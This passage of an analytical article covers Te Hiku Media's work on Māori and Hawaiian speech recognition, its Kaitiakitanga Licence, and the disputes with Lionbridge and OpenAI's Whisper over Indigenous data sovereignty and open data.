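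Speaker counts support his view. Duncan and colleagues count about 71,000 highly proficient Māori speakers and another 190,000 who can hold a conversation. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has only about a dozen speakers, and each would have to record about 26 hours of speech to match the 2018 campaign. Makah also uses one long word where English would use a whole sentence, so methods designed for English may not work.

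Languages related to Māori have better prospects. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where the Indigenous languages are also mostly Polynesian, used the Māori data as a base and trained a first model with only tens of hours of local recordings. It reached about 70% accuracy. If that is also 100% minus the word error rate, the model makes about three errors in every ten words, and its transcripts would need heavy correction. This is still a good start from so little data, and it suggests that a large corpus in one language can greatly reduce the work needed for a related one. It does not resolve Lewis's objection for languages like Makah, which have no related language with a large corpus.

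### Lauleo

Hawaiian, another Polynesian language, has an archive problem much like the one in Kaitaia. Larry Kimura, a professor at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, estimates that one hour of archival speech takes about 30 hours to transcribe, through several drafts. *UH Hilo Hawaiian language college turns to AI* (Enright, 2025) describes Lauleo, the project Te Hiku Media started in response. Its partners are the university's Hawaiian language college, Ka Haka ʻUla O Keʻelikōlani; Kanaeokana, a network of more than 70 schools and organisations; and Awaiaulu, which trains people and develops resources to connect Hawaiian knowledge of the past with the present.

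Like the New Zealand project, Lauleo used an app that showed people sentences to read aloud. Teams of four or more competed from 23 February to 2 March 2025 for a first prize of $5,000, and each team had to read for at least four hours in total. Ka Wai Ola reports that about 1,200 people recorded 420 hours, an average of 21 minutes each, which is nearly three times the New Zealand average. *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) gives 413 hours. Mahelona called it "an absurd amount of speech data".

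Mahelona co-created the app Lauleo, according to Kamehameha Schools' *Lend your leo to new ʻōiwi-run app meant to amplify ‘ōlelo Hawaiʻi*. He told Ka Wai Ola that he feels a *kuleana*, or responsibility, "not a desire", to serve Hawaiʻi, and that it has always pulled him back. Lauleo is the clearest way he has acted on that responsibility while living in Aotearoa.

The organisers hoped to finish the first speech-to-text tool for Hawaiian in 2025. In *Mai Ho`omāuna i ka `Ai*, Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, including Kimura, had already used about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text to help OpenAI's Whisper choose between possible transcripts, and got a small but significant improvement. "First" must therefore mean the first tool for the public, not the first Hawaiian speech recognition.

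At the end of March 2025 the team was still processing the Lauleo recordings. That December, Mahelona gave a talk titled *Te Hiku: Lauleo* at a NeurIPS event for Indigenous researchers, but the programme entry doesn't mention a finished model. Te Hiku Media does not appear to have announced one since, so the campaign has produced a large corpus but, as far as is publicly known, no working tool.

Te Hiku Media holds the Hawaiian recordings under the same guardianship principles as its Māori data. It plans to charge the language community an affordable subscription for the eventual tools and spend the income on development and the language's other digital needs. The organisers present this as a step towards "true data sovereignty", but for now a Māori organisation in New Zealand keeps the data. Keolu Fox, a Native Hawaiian genome scientist, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that making Hawaiian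 AI is not enough and that Native Hawaiians need to store it themselves. He wasn't criticising Lauleo in particular, but it does not yet meet his standard.

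## Public stands on who controls language data

In April 2018, the year of the Kōrero Māori campaign, Mahelona warned Pacific people at a technology summit in Auckland that their knowledge was valuable and that companies could profit from it, according to RNZ's *Warning for Pacific people over indigenous data use* (2018). Around that time, an American company began asking Māori speakers for recordings.

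### The Lionbridge offer

Lionbridge, a company that translates products and adapts them for foreign markets, offered US$45 an hour for Māori speech on behalf of a client. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes what is almost certainly the same request without naming the company. It says a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings to use in real-time translation services, shortly after Te Hiku Media had developed the first version of its own recording app.

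Te Hiku Media refused, and its team called the request "indigenous data theft". Because the offer was paid and anyone could decline it, that description makes sense only if the language belongs to Māori collectively, so that no single speaker has the right to sell it. Mahelona also made an economic argument, telling the ITU that companies with access to the data would "definitely profit from it", and that people would then get the "privilege" of paying for services built on knowledge their own communities had passed down. A speaker would be paid once, while the company could keep selling the product for years, including to the speaker's relatives.

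Te Hiku Media published a video about Lionbridge rather than refusing privately, most likely because the company was approaching individuals, who could still have accepted after Te Hiku Media refused. Mahelona later told Blackwell that large technology companies hire third parties to collect data from Indigenous communities because they don't want people to know they are doing it. He gave no evidence for that motive, and a company might hire a contractor simply because the contractor already knows translators. Still, a speaker who deals only with a contractor may never learn who ends up with the recordings.

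The Spinoff reported that Te Hiku Media had to fend off other corporations that wanted its corpus. A few years later, the language-learning company Duolingo sought to build tools for learning Māori. Mahelona told the Pulitzer Center that this was "just like taking our land and selling it back to us".

Not every Māori expert took Te Hiku Media's side. The ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, wrote that the station had a conflict of interest because it was competing with a larger company for the right to digitise the language. He argued that te reo Māori does not belong to any one person or iwi, or even to Māori, and that everyone should use it everywhere. He thought only one of the ten criteria for digital colonialism he had drawn up earlier could apply to Lionbridge: failing to explain the risks to the people whose content it digitised. He thought that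 criterion could apply equally to Te Hiku Media.

Te Hiku Media did have a conflict of interest, since a rival corpus would have made its own less valuable, but that did not make it wrong. Taiuru was not defending Lionbridge either. In the same post, he warned that nobody can take back a recorded voice, and he called Māori speech recognition colonisation whoever builds it. He sounded closer to Mahelona in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, a 2023 Thomson Reuters Foundation article in Context, where he said that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised".

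### The Kaitiakitanga Licence

Te Hiku Media also needed rules for the requests it wanted to accept, so it wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. It made separate versions for its data and for each of its main tools.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which outside developers use its language software. Te Hiku Media may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, the license forbids surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Mahelona's slides for SIGUL add discrimination and persecution to the list. Explaining the concern about surveillance, he told Blackwell that software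 that understood a minority's language would be useful to a government or company that wanted to watch that minority.

The licence also requires any benefit from the data, including money, to go back to its source, and Te Hiku Media reinvests it in the language, according to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*.

Developers who send recordings through Te Hiku Media's interface remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku Media may use them to improve its service. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, the same rule applies to the transcription service, Kaituhi, and no one may use it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that ban, a company could run its own audio through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts. The pronunciation app, Rongo, processes recordings on the user's phone. If users choose to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian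 of the recordings and the scores the app gave them, and may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research.

A kaitiaki, or guardian, has a duty to the people whose knowledge is in a recording and to their descendants, whereas a copyright owner can sell or withhold the recording without owing them anything. Mahelona compares guardianship to the Indigenous view of land, in which people have a responsibility to look after a place and the place looks after them. But he conceded to Blackwell that in court Te Hiku Media would have to claim copyright. Its legal power over outsiders therefore comes from copyright and contract, while guardianship limits how it uses that power. Those limits depend mainly on its board and customs. Te Hiku Media also holds copyright in the licence's wording, which nobody may reuse without its approval.

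An open-source licence, by contrast, lets anyone use, change and pass on the material for any purpose, usually on light conditions such as crediting the author. Te Hiku Media objects in its own licence that most Māori and other Indigenous people may not have the resources to benefit from public goods. A company with its own data centres, for example, can gain far more from a free corpus than a rural school can.

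In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that Te Hiku Media was the only organisation that had used the licence and that there were questions about whether anyone could enforce it. However, the Service Innovation Lab, a New Zealand government team, announced in an undated post, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, that it had permission to use the licence for content based on Māori knowledge. It kept ordinary open licences for the rest of its work. The Pulitzer Center's article may have missed this, or may have meant only organisations that wanted Te Hiku Media's own data.

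By April 2024, Kukutai reported, anyone who wanted access to the Papa Reo interface had to sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the forbidden purposes. That gives Te Hiku Media a contract to rely on against users who break the rules, but not against a company that never signed and collected its Māori speech elsewhere. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, so Kukutai concluded that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. No court appears to have ruled on the licence.

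The Kaitiakitanga License has had more influence as a model for others. Mozilla's Common Voice project, which collects voice donations in many languages for anyone to download, began exploring a similar licence in 2021. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022, updated October 2023) reports growing interest and links to a guide for communities that want to write their own. Te Hiku Media gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities because it has too few staff to answer everyone.

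Te Hiku Media has also accepted limits on its use of other people's recordings. Its arrangement with the public broadcaster, which RNZ (2024) announced, covers only material that has already aired, and rules out making money from access to it or reusing it in ways the parties haven't agreed. But such licences are still far from standard. Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (June 2026) reported that some experts were calling for Indigenous data licences that recognise collective ownership.

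### The essay on Whisper

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a speech recognition model called Whisper in September 2022. It had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times the 310 hours that Te Hiku Media's volunteers had recorded in their campaign.

In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), Mahelona, Gianna Leoni, Duncan and Miles Thompson objected to how OpenAI had obtained this material. They were surprised at how little attention Whisper had received when people on Twitter were criticising image generators for appropriating artists' work. They asked how the makers of systems like Whisper had obtained Indigenous data, who had let them have it, and what entitled them to build something new from it and release the result to the public. The programmer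 Simon Willison (2023) linked to the essay on his blog and quoted its main questions.

Te Hiku Media had also turned against YouTube and Facebook over that last question. Someone who puts a recording of a grandparent online may want other Māori to hear it without agreeing that a company can train a product on it. The uploader may not be the speaker, so even the uploader's consent might not be enough.

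The team also tested whether Whisper could be useful to them by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training, on Māori and New Zealand English recordings they held under the Kaitiakitanga Licence. The word error rate fell significantly, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the essay. The new version also added punctuation and transcribed speech closer to word for word. The team still said they would not use such a model in their services, because of how OpenAI had gathered the data and the harm that outsiders could do by building tools for Indigenous languages.

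Te Hiku Media could make that decision because it had enough recordings to train its own model. Duncan and colleagues write that the principles of data sovereignty compel them to use data collected with proper permission, and they trained their bilingual model from scratch on their own recordings. It has 120 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the large versions of Whisper have 1,550 million. A community without thousands of hours of its own recordings would give up much more by refusing Whisper.

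OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. Context instead quoted a general statement from the company's website about working with industry leaders and policymakers to develop AI in a trustworthy way. The statement did not answer any of the essay's questions.

A more detailed exchange took place on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how others could use their data, and retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings. This was probably Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, who had praised the Kaitiakitanga Licence to the Pulitzer Center. Another user, Sanchit Gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only OpenAI had the training data. As a workaround, he suggested that developers set the probability of Māori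 to zero in the step where Whisper predicts which language is being spoken, so that it never produces a Māori transcript. This would affect only the copy a developer was using, and the model would still contain whatever it had learned from the recordings.

Mahelona joined the discussion, thanked Gandhi and explained that Te Hiku Media wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, but didn't want access to it. He raised the same concern about FLEURS, the public benchmark on which his team's model later did badly. Gandhi answered that a transparent paper described how FLEURS was made, and that OpenAI had used it to evaluate Whisper but not to train it.

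That was a fair answer about where FLEURS came from, but a company could be completely open about its sources and still end up with poor Māori. The benchmark's sentences are translations of Wikipedia text, and Duncan and colleagues found that only four mention Māori people, and all four are about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. In a sentence about heavy traffic, the translator used *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy.

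### Technology companies and colonisation

Mahelona sees Whisper and Lionbridge as part of the history of colonization. "Data is the last frontier of colonization," he told the Pulitzer Center. He told Blackwell that colonisers have already taken the land, and that companies now want the language and knowledge that remain.

In the slides for his 2022 conference talk, Mahelona wrote that people in the 18th century took artefacts and put them in museums, and that people in the 21st take data and put it in Common Voice. He also compared open data to national parks, for which governments took Indigenous land in the name of the public good. On one slide, he imagined companies promising to stop taking data once they have all they need, and likened this to the United States Congress's 1993 apology to Hawaiians for the overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom a century earlier.

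The comparison with land is limited because copying a recording leaves the original in place, while people who lose land can no longer live on it. When its data is copied, a community loses control of it, and perhaps income. The museum comparison best fits recordings that an institution won't return to a community on copyright grounds, a problem Mahelona mentions in the same talk. It fits Common Voice less well, because that project relies on volunteers and gives everyone a copy.

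Mahelona told Mozilla that sometimes the best thing companies can do is "just stay away and let us get on with it". He said companies that want to help should give communities resources, or discounts on them, so that the communities can build the technology and gain the skills. Te Hiku Media had itself received a discount on its AI computer. In his slides, he applies the same principle to research grants, which he thinks should go first to the Indigenous group, for it to share with its partners.

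He doesn't expect companies to follow this advice. He told Mozilla that it was "inevitable, unfortunately" that large firms would learn to replicate Indigenous languages. He thought their versions could make money without ever being good enough to truly benefit the speakers. A company like Google could offer translation for free and earn money by showing advertisements to the people who came to its site to use it.

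The first half of this prediction has come true. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), reposted from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, calls the leading chatbots' Māori impressive and says the companies built it on text and audio they took from Māori communities and academics without permission. The second half now looks doubtful if "good" means fluent writing, but Mahelona was also talking about benefit, which fluency doesn't show. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, says in the same article that Māori had no input into these models and "don't own the output".

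### The case for open data

The best argument against Mahelona's position is that speakers need tools now, on the devices they already use. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on reviving Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a website that reads text aloud is important, but not the same as having the technology on everyone's phone. Apple and Google control most phone software, so a community that keeps its data from large companies may also keep its language off its children's phones. Each year of delay matters when learners otherwise use English on their devices.

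Restrictions also achieve less once companies have the language. An interviewee in Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Maori* (2025) said of the corporations that "they've got our language already". He added that a language is not a property right and called for a balance that respects both sides.

Te Hiku Media's experience supports the case for openness. Its speech models depended on free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and on NVIDIA's processors. In his slides Mahelona tells other communities to "embrace open software & hardware", and Jones spoke in 2019 about the opportunities that open source offers Indigenous people. The Whisper test was possible only because OpenAI had released the model for anyone to adapt. Some people who are just as committed to their language have adapted it, including Larry Kimura, whose college is a partner in Lauleo and who co-wrote the paper on adapting Whisper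 to Hawaiian.

The charge of hypocrisy against Mahelona fails if his position rests on consent, because Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to give their software away, while nobody asked the Māori speakers whose speech was used to train Whisper. His slides make the modest claim that "Open isn't a catchall for good". His broader claim that open goods mostly help the privileged is harder to defend, because Te Hiku Media, a small charity in a poor rural town, used them to build a speech recognition system. He could answer that Te Hiku Media also needed government grants and an unusually large amount of recorded speech, which most communities lack.

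Te Hiku Media responds to the argument about speed by saying that bad tools can do damage. Learners copy what they hear, and anyone can reproduce the faulty sentences in a public dataset. Jones told Scoop (2024) that it was unacceptable for global companies to lag in Māori pronunciation, and that the bigger problem was that no proficient speakers helped to make their tools. Dialect is another concern. Keegan, who is working on a Māori voice project at Waikato, said in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) that the richness of the language comes through in dialects that a general, common Māori leaves out. These are good reasons to involve Māori speakers, but they don't show that the data must stay closed. A company could hire experts and still publish their work, or keep a corpus private and still use it poorly.

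According to the Pulitzer Center, Jones and Mahelona know they will eventually need large companies as partners if they want voice assistants on iPhones and Android phones to speak Māori. Jones described the licence as preparation for this. The licence would let a company use the data if that company respected Māori values, stayed within the speakers' consent and passed the benefits back to Māori. Jones told Context in 2023 that Te Hiku Media had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He said Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks their language.

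Mahelona's fullest statements on these questions date from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 he spoke in public mainly about Lauleo. No large technology company appears to have announced an agreement to use Te Hiku Media's data under the licence. These companies have less reason to seek one than they did in 2018, because their chatbots already write Māori well.
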